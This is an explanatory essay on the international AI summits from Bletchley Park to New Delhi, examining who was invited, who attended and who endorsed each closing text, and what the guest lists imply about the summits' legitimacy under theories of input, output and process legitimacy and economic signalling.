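# Who was invited and who signed at the AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, and what this says about their legitimacy

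## What are the AI summits, and how can a guest list signal legitimacy?

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government and ministers discuss artificial intelligence with AI companies, academics and some civil society organisations (campaign groups, trade unions, charities). The United Kingdom convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time). South Korea, France and India have hosted later summits. The next will be in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. Each host so far has published a closing text and the names of the governments that backed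 it.

| Date | Host | Official name | Stated theme | Closing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Safe development of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-host | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration with an annexed Statement of Intent (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) |
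| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-host | AI Action Summit | AI in the public interest; narrower digital divides | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 18–19 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | Sharing AI's benefits across humanity | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |

Seoul has two lists of names because leaders and ministers met separately. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as supporting the leaders' declaration of 21 May, and 27 countries and the EU as supporting the ministers' statement a day later. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* dates the New Delhi meeting to 18–19 February, but Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that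 the declaration did not come out until late on Saturday the 21st.

The AI summit series has no founding charter and no rules on who belongs to it. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, called it "an improvised sequence of summits". After consulting people who organised the early meetings, they saw the informality as partly a strength, because governments kept meeting regularly without first negotiating a framework. They also proposed criteria for admission to a core group, such as national AI capability or jurisdiction over the companies that build the leading models. Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in an update to the memo also titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by hosts and an ad hoc secretariat,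 and they again argued for the core group.

So the host draws up the invitations, picks the theme and publishes the names at the end, and a government that thinks it should have been invited has no rule to appeal to. The theme has changed with each host. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser in New Delhi, told Transformer that the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park" (*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*).

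None of the closing texts is a treaty, so no parliament ratifies them, no court can enforce them, and a later government can drop them without breaking the law. Their verbs roughly indicate the level of commitment. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK Government published in 2023, the countries "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve to work together", and the leaders at Seoul "aim" and "strive". Fortune describes the New Delhi Declaration as nonbinding, and CADE describes its principles as voluntary. Reporters often write that a government "signed" one of these texts, which means only that the government's name appears under it.

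Such a text can still have effects. Velasco and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had built on commitments from earlier summits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, warns that the summits can also lend legitimacy to voluntary regimes, creating an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. Both views depend on people outside a summit paying attention to what it adopts, and without that attention its legitimacy would hardly matter.

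### What legitimacy means

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes issuing rules and using penalties or rewards to get others to comply. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. A summit could have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Good publicity could win it acceptance it doesn't deserve, or it could deserve acceptance but be unknown outside a few ministries.

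Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, whose rules have serious consequences. The right at stake in the summits is a smaller one, to set norms, which means describing what responsible conduct with AI looks like and expecting others to give that description some weight. Buchanan and Keohane's account of authority helps define that weight. People under a legitimate institution have a content-independent reason to follow its rules, one that holds whatever they think of a particular rule, as a club member does after agreeing to follow the club's rules. Suppose officials in a country that stayed away from Bletchley adopt the declaration's account of frontier risks. The summit's legitimacy explains at least part of their decision if they adopt the account because a broad group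 of governments agreed on it, but plays no part if they adopt it because they find it convincing.

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, explains where such a right could come from in democratic states, starting from Lincoln's phrase about government by and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, which means that binding decisions should originate in the authentic preferences of the constituency. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, which means that decisions should serve the common interest and solve problems that members cannot solve on their own. Pursuing one can undermine the other. Consensus provides strong input legitimacy, since whoever has consented cannot complain afterwards. But where preferences conflict, Scharpf warns, "the search for consensus may prevent the adoption of any effective solution".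 A summit host faces this difficulty when it brings in more governments and still wants a text that all of them will endorse.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt uses "throughput", or process legitimacy, to describe the quality of the decision-making between input and output. She judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Better output may offset weak input, and better input may offset weak output. A good process can't make up for weakness in either, but a biased or incompetent one discredits both. A summit's list of governments is evidence about input, but it doesn't show matters of process such as who wrote the drafts, who saw them and whether the host listened to outsiders.

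These criteria apply only loosely to a two-day meeting. Scharpf and Schmidt wrote about political systems with elections and enforceable law, and Scharpf thinks democratic legitimacy also needs a constituency whose members share some sense of "we". Buchanan and Keohane find no such public at the global level, which is one reason they do not require global institutions to be democratic in the way states are.

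They reject two simpler standards as well, and both rejections matter to anyone tempted to score a summit by counting flags. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens' rights, and a government without legitimacy has none to pass on. The consent of democratic states is not enough either. Weak states often cannot afford to stay out of an institution, so their consent is less than voluntary, and democratic governments tend to disregard the interests of foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane's own standard has these parts:

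- Democratic states give their continuing consent. Without it there is a strong presumption against the institution.
- The institution does not persist in serious injustice, it delivers benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver much better, and its conduct matches its declared procedures and goals. These conditions count by degree: the more fully an institution meets them, the stronger its claim.
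- Outsiders such as campaign groups, researchers and legislators get enough information to judge all this, and can contest the institution's goals and the question of whom it answers to.

By this standard, a longer list of endorsing governments helps with the first item if the added governments are democracies, but by itself it does little for the other two.

Critics of the summits often appeal to another principle, that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Scharpf describes how the German central bank could breach this principle by setting interest rates that were fully legitimate in Germany but put people out of work in France, where nobody had chosen the policy. Buchanan and Keohane similarly fault the World Bank for answering to its biggest donors without ensuring a meaningful role for those who live under its rules. But they do not endorse the full principle, because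 they hold that an institution can at present be legitimate even if not everyone it affects takes part in evaluating its goals.

The principle gives a seat to those whom a decision affects, and a declaration that changes nobody's conduct affects hardly anyone. So although the leaders of ten countries and the EU recognised in the Seoul Declaration that AI's benefits and risks will affect all states, that alone doesn't entitle every state to a seat. Outsiders have their best claim to one when the talks have consequences, but the leading powers have most reason to keep those talks small. Lucia Velasco, the Oxford memo's lead author, asked Transformer's reporter what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development.

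### When an act carries information

Most of the evidence that would settle these questions is hard for outsiders to see. Buchanan and Keohane observe that outsiders can check whether states consent to an institution and whether those states are democracies, but struggle to find out whether it works or follows its own procedures. The guest list is the part of a summit that anyone can inspect, so people use it to judge the rest. Economists have a theory of when such an inference is sound.

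Michael Spence explained signalling in 1973 with an example from hiring. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and schooling does not change this. A unit of schooling costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones only ½, because they find study easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets *y* units ends up with 2 − *y*, which is less than the 1 they would get without schooling if *y* is above 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − *y*/2, which is more than 1 if *y* is below 2. When *y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the schooling, so employers can correctly identify them by it even though it did not make them more productive.

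If schooling were equally difficult for both groups, both would make the same choice, and a diploma would carry no information, however difficult it was to earn. An act signals a quality only if it is harder for those who lack that quality. For a summit host, the quality might be a real wish to hear from governments that disagree with it. For a guest, it might be an intention to act on the text.

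In a hypothetical case, Northland announces a summit for the whole world and invites Southland, its main adversary. Northland's allies grumble, and Southland's diplomats will try to weaken every passage they dislike. A host that only wanted its friends to approve a finished draft would be taking a large risk, since it could lose the draft. A host seeking wide agreement risks much less, so the invitation is some evidence that Northland wants such agreement. The evidence is weaker if Southland's minister attends the opening ceremony but has no part in the negotiations, because either kind of host could allow that at little risk.

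Now let the summit close with a statement that AI should be safe and benefit everyone, with no demands on anybody. Eastland plans strict rules for AI developers; Westland plans none. Both endorse the statement at a price of roughly zero, and a reader of the list cannot tell them apart. Adding forty more governments on the same terms would make the list longer without making it any easier to predict what a single one of them will do. (The reader might pick up something else. If Westland's voters detest Northland, appearing beside it has a price after all, and says something about relations between the two.)

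Refusing to sign usually causes a government more trouble than signing. If Westland declines while its neighbours endorse the text, the host takes offence and journalists start asking questions. A government with no objection would have little reason to put up with that, so a refusal tells observers that Westland objects to something. But until its ministers explain, observers can't tell whether they think the text is too strict, too weak or badly drafted. If voters at home cheer the refusal, it may cause the government no trouble overall, and then it is weak evidence of any objection to the substance.

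All of this affects what people believe, so it bears directly on sociological legitimacy. It is only evidence about normative legitimacy, and only to the extent that the audience has interpreted the act correctly.

### Invitation, attendance and endorsement

An audience must know who did what to interpret an act correctly. At the real summits this is often unclear, because the published lists don't distinguish between who was invited, who attended, and who was named under the closing text.

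The Bletchley Declaration lists names under the words "The countries represented were", which is formally a record of attendance but also serves as the list of endorsers. Below the list, the UK Government added that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, where the list does not show it as represented. At Seoul, Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* counted representatives of 19 countries, but 27 countries endorsed the ministers' statement. The agency may have counted only the delegations it saw in the room.

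The Paris figures do not show how many governments attended without signing. The text in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) opens by referring to participants from over 100 countries. Climate Action, an environmental news outlet, counted 61 countries among the signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The difference of about forty is not a count of governments that declined to sign, because the participants included company staff, academics and campaigners, and a country could have such people in Paris without sending a minister.

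The number of endorsements for the New Delhi declaration rose after the summit. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's state broadcaster, gave 88 endorsing countries and international organisations on the evening of 21 February. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian government information portal, gives 91, presumably because three more endorsed it later.

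Invitations are much less well documented than signatures, since hosts have mostly not published whom they invited. The AI Now Institute describes the summits as typically invite-only and complains of "organizational opacity". Sarkar (2026), in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance*, reports criticism that the French organisers invited very few civil society and academic bodies, and fewer still from developing countries. Refusals are even less well documented, because a list of endorsers doesn't record which governments declined.

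The lists alone don't show why a country is missing. Mexico is absent from the Bletchley list but appears in the ministers' statement at Seoul, while Brazil is on the Bletchley list but absent from the Seoul statement. The United Kingdom may not have invited Mexico to Bletchley, or Mexico may have declined. Brazil may not have been invited to Seoul, may have been invited and sent nobody, or may have sent a delegation that would not endorse the statement. Its absence would reflect the hosts' decision in the first case and Brazil's own in the last.

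Buchanan and Keohane suggest how outsiders will treat such gaps, drawing on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. A buyer whom the seller won't allow to bring a mechanic concludes that the car is bad. By that reasoning, a host that keeps its invitations private should expect people to assume the worst about how it chose its guests. The inference is weaker for summits than for cars, because hosts also have an innocent reason for secrecy, which is that publishing the invitations would embarrass every government that turned one down. Buchanan and Keohane grant that openness can do harm, for instance when negotiators in public view strike aggressive poses, and they treat the case for transparency as a very strong presumption that good reasons can rebut. Avoiding embarrassment is a reason to withhold names, but not much of a reason to withhold the criteria for choosing them,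 which a host could publish without exposing anybody.

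## Who was invited to Bletchley Park, and on what grounds?

The British government published the names of the governments and organisations coming to Bletchley Park, but not the names of those it had invited. Its reasons for choosing them are scattered across speeches, answers to Parliament and posts by the organisers, and are not all consistent.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event first published online in late September, gives the fullest statement of who would be invited and why. The summit would bring together governments, researchers, campaigners and firms that had "already done thinking in this area". The area was frontier AI, particularly the risks that someone would misuse a model, for example to make a biological weapon, and that people would lose control of one. The government would limit attendance to around 100 because it thought its objectives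 needed a small and focused discussion.

Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit with the former diplomat Jonathan Black, also pointed to the size of the building. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, he wrote on X that the limit "means making very tough decisions about invitations!" Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford said only companies "building the most powerful models" would get a place. He said the aim was to scrutinise the companies whose systems might be dangerous, and denied that it was a way to "pull up the drawbridge".

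The UK government gave other grounds for its invitations elsewhere. Asked in Parliament whether the Chinese genomics company BGI had been invited, it said it had considered national security when choosing guests. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023) spoke of "the countries most advanced in using" AI. A government summary of the consultations before the summit called the guests "globally representative".

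No single guest list could satisfy all of these grounds. A list of the most advanced users of AI would hardly have included Rwanda, and a representative sample of the world's governments would have included far more than three from Africa. The British government never explained how it weighed the grounds against each other, so a country that wasn't invited could not tell which one it had failed to meet.

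The UK government published the guest list on 31 October, the day before the summit, according to the update log on its page. Until then, outsiders could not compare the guests with the stated grounds for inviting them. Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* reports that The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, asked the technology department for the list about two weeks before the summit. The department replied that it was "entirely normal for summits of this nature" not to confirm attendees so early. Sunak's spokesman would not discuss "the ins and outs of invite lists", The Independent reported.

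Requests after the event produced little more information. The UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) records a request for both the invitation list and the attendance list. Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, described the guests in general terms and pointed to the names already online. When a Labour MP asked in January 2024 for the people behind those names, Bhatti replied in the UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024) that the list showed who had confirmed before the summit. He promised a more detailed one "in due course".

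The late notice probably did more harm than the secrecy. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) reports that participants from outside government learned of their places a month or less before the meeting. British visas took three weeks on average, and many people from developing countries also had to find money for the journey, so the short notice could have excluded some of them even if the host didn't intend it.

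### Who was on the list

The attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 120 entries besides the host. Even if each body sent only one person, attendance would have exceeded the limit of "around 100", so the limit was somewhat flexible.

| Group on the attendee list | Entries | From Africa | From Latin America | From South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments besides the host | 27 | 3 (Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda) | 1 (Brazil) | 1 (India) |
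| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | 1 (African Commission on Human and People's Rights) | 1 (National University of Córdoba, Argentina) | 0 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 1 (Rise Networks, Nigeria) | 0 | 0 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the 86 academic, civil society and industry bodies came from these regions, and one of the three, the African Commission, is an organ of the African Union and so fits poorly under civil society. The University of Oxford alone has three entries, one under its own name and one each for its Blavatnik School of Government and the Oxford Internet Institute. India's government was on the list, but no Indian company, university or campaign group was. China was better represented, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the safety organisation Concordia AI, and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent.

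UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry entries had their headquarters in the United States. The list did not fully follow Clifford's rule for companies. It includes the data-analysis company Palantir, the cybersecurity company Darktrace and the trade association techUK, none of which was building the most powerful models.

Hall and Ray credit the host with bringing in governments from the Global South, including Indonesia, Kenya and the Philippines, but call the region's presence outside government "middling at best". Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, was harsher and argued that the summit would appeal only to a narrow set of countries. The guest list supports Hall and Ray on governments, but supports Lehuedé on participants from outside government. Who those participants were matters for input legitimacy, because a Kenyan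 minister may not tell a summit what Kenyan workers or researchers would have told it.

### Chile, New Zealand and Russia

The declaration names 28 countries and the European Union. Apart from two countries, these match the attendee list, which omits the host and lists the European Commission instead of the EU.

Chile is on the declaration but not on the attendee list. The most likely explanation is that it confirmed too late to be on the list, which included only those who had confirmed beforehand.

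New Zealand, by contrast, missed the summit but joined the declaration later. Three days before the summit, its officials still expected to attend and were working out with London what level of representation suited a country with a caretaker government, according to RNZ's *New Zealand representatives to join world-first global AI summit* (2023). In the end nobody represented New Zealand, and RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) gives that as the reason it did not sign. (The headline overcounts the countries by one.) New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. In the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, its technology minister, Judith Collins, called the declaration "an important international agreement" and mentioned that her government had already signed in Seoul that May. New Zealand's absence from the declaration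 for almost a year was therefore not an objection to it. The UK Government records no other country as joining after the summit.

Russia is on neither list. The British government has not said whether it invited Russia, but some indirect evidence suggests it did not. On 21 October, Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that every invited nation was sending senior representatives. If that was right, Russia was not invited, since it was not among the governments that confirmed. The report relied on anonymous sources eleven days before the summit, when plans could still change. But Britain weighed national security in its invitations and had Ukraine as a guest, so an invitation to Russia would have been surprising.

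Bloomberg's report also gives reason to qualify Sunak's boast, in his closing speech, that every nation represented had signed (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). With both the United States and China present, this was an achievement. But Britain had chosen the guests, so their unanimity doesn't show how the governments left out would have responded to the same text.

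### The dispute over China

In June 2023 Downing Street said only that it would invite "like-minded" countries, which seemed to leave China out. Senior members of Sunak's Conservative Party objected. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons defence committee, compared AI with nuclear power and wanted "total buy-in from the start" (Devlin, 2023, *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*). Alicia Kearns, chair of the foreign affairs committee, wanted to understand China's capabilities better and to seek global standards.

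GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* records that experts at a workshop on the summit's aims also gave reasons to invite China early. They thought China was likely to be excluded from other forums where governments discuss AI, such as the OECD and the G7. They also thought that its policy might be open to influence only for a while, and that it would be more likely to reject principles that Western states had begun to write without it. One participant opposed an invitation.

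By September the government had changed course. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, announced China's invitation and said that Britain could not protect its public "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", as VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reported. The timing was awkward because the public had just learned that a parliamentary researcher had been arrested on suspicion of spying for China. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times that he was still "working through" what part China would play.

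Sunak defended the decision on 26 October, arguing that there could be "no serious strategy" for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. On this argument, which concerns output legitimacy, China should come because an agreement without one of the main developers could not solve the problem. The argument does not justify inviting countries that are merely affected by AI, such as Chile or Rwanda.

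*Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had written to ask him to cancel the invitation. She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and had already used technology to oppress millions of people. She also thought that the concerns that had led Britain to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network should have guided the invitations, and that no reasonable person expected China to keep to what a summit agreed. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the policy "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, an MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, thought the invitation was broadly good news, even though China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing".

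Seely's worry applies to this summit more than Truss's last point does. The summit's text is not binding, so China has little to break, but it might well learn something from meeting the heads of the leading AI companies.

The government addressed some of the concerns about inviting China by limiting the invitation. Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would attend the first day but not the second, which was for like-minded countries. China Daily (2023), a Chinese state newspaper, had already called it "ludicrous" that a leading AI country might wait on the sidelines for others to decide, and had blamed objections from Washington. In the event, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that, according to China's science ministry, its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had also attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, though he was missing from the official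 photograph.

### What the invitation signalled

In Spence's model, the invitation is informative if it was easier for Sunak to make than for a host with no real interest in China's agreement. It was still difficult for him. Prominent figures in his own party attacked him for it in the week before the summit, and he had to admit that he could not be certain China would turn up. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) adds a diplomatic risk, because the United States had just tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China and Britain was expected to stay close to the American approach. A host who wanted only a friendly audience could more easily have held the summit of like-minded countries that Downing Street had first described. Sunak's decision to give that up is decent evidence that he wanted China's name on the declaration.

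Inviting China despite the political risk is much weaker evidence that Sunak wanted to hear its views, because a host looking for prestige would have taken the same risk. Joe Biden, Olaf Scholz and Justin Trudeau were staying away, and China's presence would help make up for that. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have seen leadership on AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy, though Gill also thought he sincerely believed in the cause. Leaving Wu out of the second day's public events probably reduced the political risk at home. But if Wu was in a ministerial meeting that day, as his ministry said, China had more access than the British public could see, which makes the invitation harder to interpret.

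China's response is some evidence in Sunak's favour. China attended despite the new chip controls, and it signed the declaration. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the Chinese delegation asked for more representation of developing countries in AI governance, an awkward request given the host's guest list. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that China's leaders had repeatedly praised Bletchley's role in international AI governance, and that concern about catastrophic risks had grown among China's AI experts. The summit may not have caused that concern, but the praise is a sign that it had sociological legitimacy in Beijing, where a summit of like-minded countries would probably have had none.

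Britain's largest claim for the declaration also depends on China's signature. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers said that the 28 signatories represented "a majority of the world's population and economy". This is correct, but they represent a majority of the population only because both China and India signed. Each has about 1.4 billion of the world's 8 billion people, and if either had not signed, the other 27 signatories would have held less than half. Without China, the signatories would still have represented a majority of the world's economy.

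The 28 countries contain a majority of the world's people, but it is doubtful that their governments all represent them. The people of China did not choose their government in a free election, and Buchanan and Keohane's standard counts the consent of democratic states. The 28 were also a minority of the world's governments, about one in seven members of the United Nations.

### The objection from unions and campaign groups

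On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI". They called it a closed-door event, too concerned with speculation about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They pointed to harms that were already happening, such as algorithms firing workers and lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the people most exposed to them.

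The International Trade Union Confederation was among the signatories. It has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute also signed, according to Cantwell-Corn (2023) in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. Both had places at Bletchley, so the complaint did not come only from people who were left out.

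The attendee list supports the unions' complaint. It includes no trade unions, while industry had techUK and the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the leading developers had set up. The broader complaint about civil society is harder to judge. The 46 academic and civil society entries outnumber the 40 from industry, but most are universities and research institutes, and one, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, belongs to the British state. Only a few, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, campaign for people harmed by AI systems today.

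The government's defence of the guest list began with the summit's subject, frontier AI. In its introduction to the summit, the government said that bias, misinformation and job losses mattered, but that other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already dealing with wider harms. On that view, it was natural to invite people who had thought about frontier AI. The letter's signatories rejected the choice of subject, so they had no reason to accept a guest list based on it. Asking for prior thinking on frontier AI is also somewhat circular, because the companies that build it are bound to score well. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group told Byline Times that those companies had an interest in moving the discussion away from present harms and towards a theoretical future.

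The unions had a stronger case against the summit's agenda than against its invitations. If affected people should have a say, and frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, then a warehouse worker has a claim to be heard, but so does everyone else. Workers have a special claim to be heard about automated hiring and firing, which was not the summit's main subject.

The government offered consultation to those without a seat at the summit. Its summary lists 24 events held beforehand, at which participants raised deepfakes, discrimination and the effect on jobs. On Schmidt's account of process legitimacy, this consultation made the summit somewhat more legitimate. But its stated aim was to hear "the widest range of domestic voices", so it gave people in Lagos or Dhaka no say. Four of the partners in the programme (the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute) also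 had seats at Bletchley.

The government's remaining argument, which it made to Parliament, was that the discussion had to be small for the summit to achieve its objectives. All 28 governments that came did sign the declaration, but the summit's size probably had little to do with that. Officials had been working on the text for weeks. Bloomberg saw a draft in October that already described AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and officials were aiming to settle the final wording by 25 October, a week before the delegates met. Unions and campaign groups could not have blocked the declaration, because they would not have been signing it. A small meeting may still have helped ministers and company heads to talk frankly.

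## Who was admitted to the smaller groups at Bletchley and Seoul?

The talks at Bletchley about testing AI models took place in a group much smaller than the summit itself. According to the programme that the UK government published two weeks beforehand, Rishi Sunak would spend the second day with "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts. The guests could therefore see in advance that the summit had two levels, but not how to qualify for the upper one, which Sunak described only as "like-minded".

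Sunak's meeting produced a statement on testing frontier models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in this inner group: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Ten companies or labs joined them: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All were American or American-owned except Mistral, which is French. The statement is formally the British chair's account of what the participants agreed, so nobody signed it.

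Seven of the ten countries make up the G7, a group of large, rich democracies whose meetings the EU also attends. Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, praised Britain for bringing in China "rather than replicating a G7-like forum" (University of Oxford, 2023). His description fits the summit as a whole, but the group that dealt with testing was the G7 plus three other countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended the leaders' meeting, according to *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, 2023), but the UN is not among the statement's participants.

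The inner group's governments planned to have models tested before and after release, with each government responsible for those developed in its own country. They would share results, exchange staff, do research together and work towards common methods and standards. But under this plan, not every member would have a model to test. According to the UK Government's summary of the summit, the companies undertook to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and to work with other countries' institutes, including the American one. Britain and the United States had only just announced these first two institutes. For Italy or Singapore, membership at first meant helping to design the tests and being promised the results.

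Even Britain's access to models depended on the companies. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

The governments in the inner group also planned to share results with "other countries where the frontier AI model will be deployed", if they could do so safely. Companies release their leading models in much of the world, so Brazil, for example, could have asked for results on that basis. But the government holding the results would decide whether sharing them was safe.

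The ministers outside Sunak's meeting joined Donelan's roundtable that day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that they discussed deepfakes in the coming year's elections and the planned "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, for which countries were to nominate expert advisers. The wider group thus had a part in assessing the science, while the smaller group handled the plan for testing.

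### Was China there on the second day?

Reuters published two conflicting accounts. On 2 November, Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported that China's representatives "were not included in the second day of talks". A day later, Reuters cited China's science ministry as saying that Wu Zhaohui had attended a ministerial meeting, which the report seems to treat as the one Sunak chaired.

The parallel sessions probably explain the conflict. South Korea's ministry describes a ministerial meeting of 28 countries on both days and a separate leaders' summit on the second day only. A "ministerial meeting" fits Donelan's session better than Sunak's. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, also says that the hosts of the first two summits invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Oliver Dowden told Bloomberg TV on the first day that it "might not be appropriate for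 China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries.

The best-supported account is that Wu took part on the second day, with the ministers rather than the leaders' group. If so, the first Reuters report was wrong about the day as a whole but right about the talks on testing. Some doubt remains because the British government would not discuss individual countries' participation, and the Chinese ministry referred questions about the arrangements to London.

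It is also unclear whether China rejected the testing statement. Reuters' second report says the Chinese ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to it, which implies that China had been asked to. But when a journalist asked Sunak why Britain had not invited China to discuss testing, he did not dispute the premise. He said it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit. Sunak's answer is the better evidence because he was the host, and it suggests that China was never asked to agree to the statement.

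### The leaders' texts in Seoul and the network of institutes

The same ten countries and the EU met again by video on 21 May 2024, with Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, as co-chairs. They adopted the Seoul Declaration, which supported the creation of more AI safety institutes, and an annex on how the institutes might cooperate. The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), refers back to the Bletchley testing statement and lists possible next steps for the institutes, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents, and building tests and datasets together. The leaders also wanted a network "among key partners", but did not say how a country would qualify as a key partner.

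On the day of the leaders' session, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced plans to bring the institutes together in San Francisco later that year, according to the Korea Economic Institute. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when Britain also took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* listed nine countries and the EU as members, the same as in December.

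| | Bletchley testing statement (November 2023) | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent (May 2024) | Network of institutes (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU |
| Kenya | No | No | Yes |

Kenya is the only member from outside the inner group. Germany may yet join in its own right. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute that would work with international partners on common standards (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

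The network publishes some of its work. In 2026 it completed its first guidance document, which advises independent evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. Its members also bring national aims to this work. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Countries outside the network can read the guidance, but they have no seat from which to argue for their own interests while members are writing it.

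### The ministers' statement in Seoul

The ministers' statement of 22 May had wider backing, from 27 countries and the EU. They agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, and planned to share testing guidance and datasets through "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". They also encouraged developing countries to take part in joint efforts.

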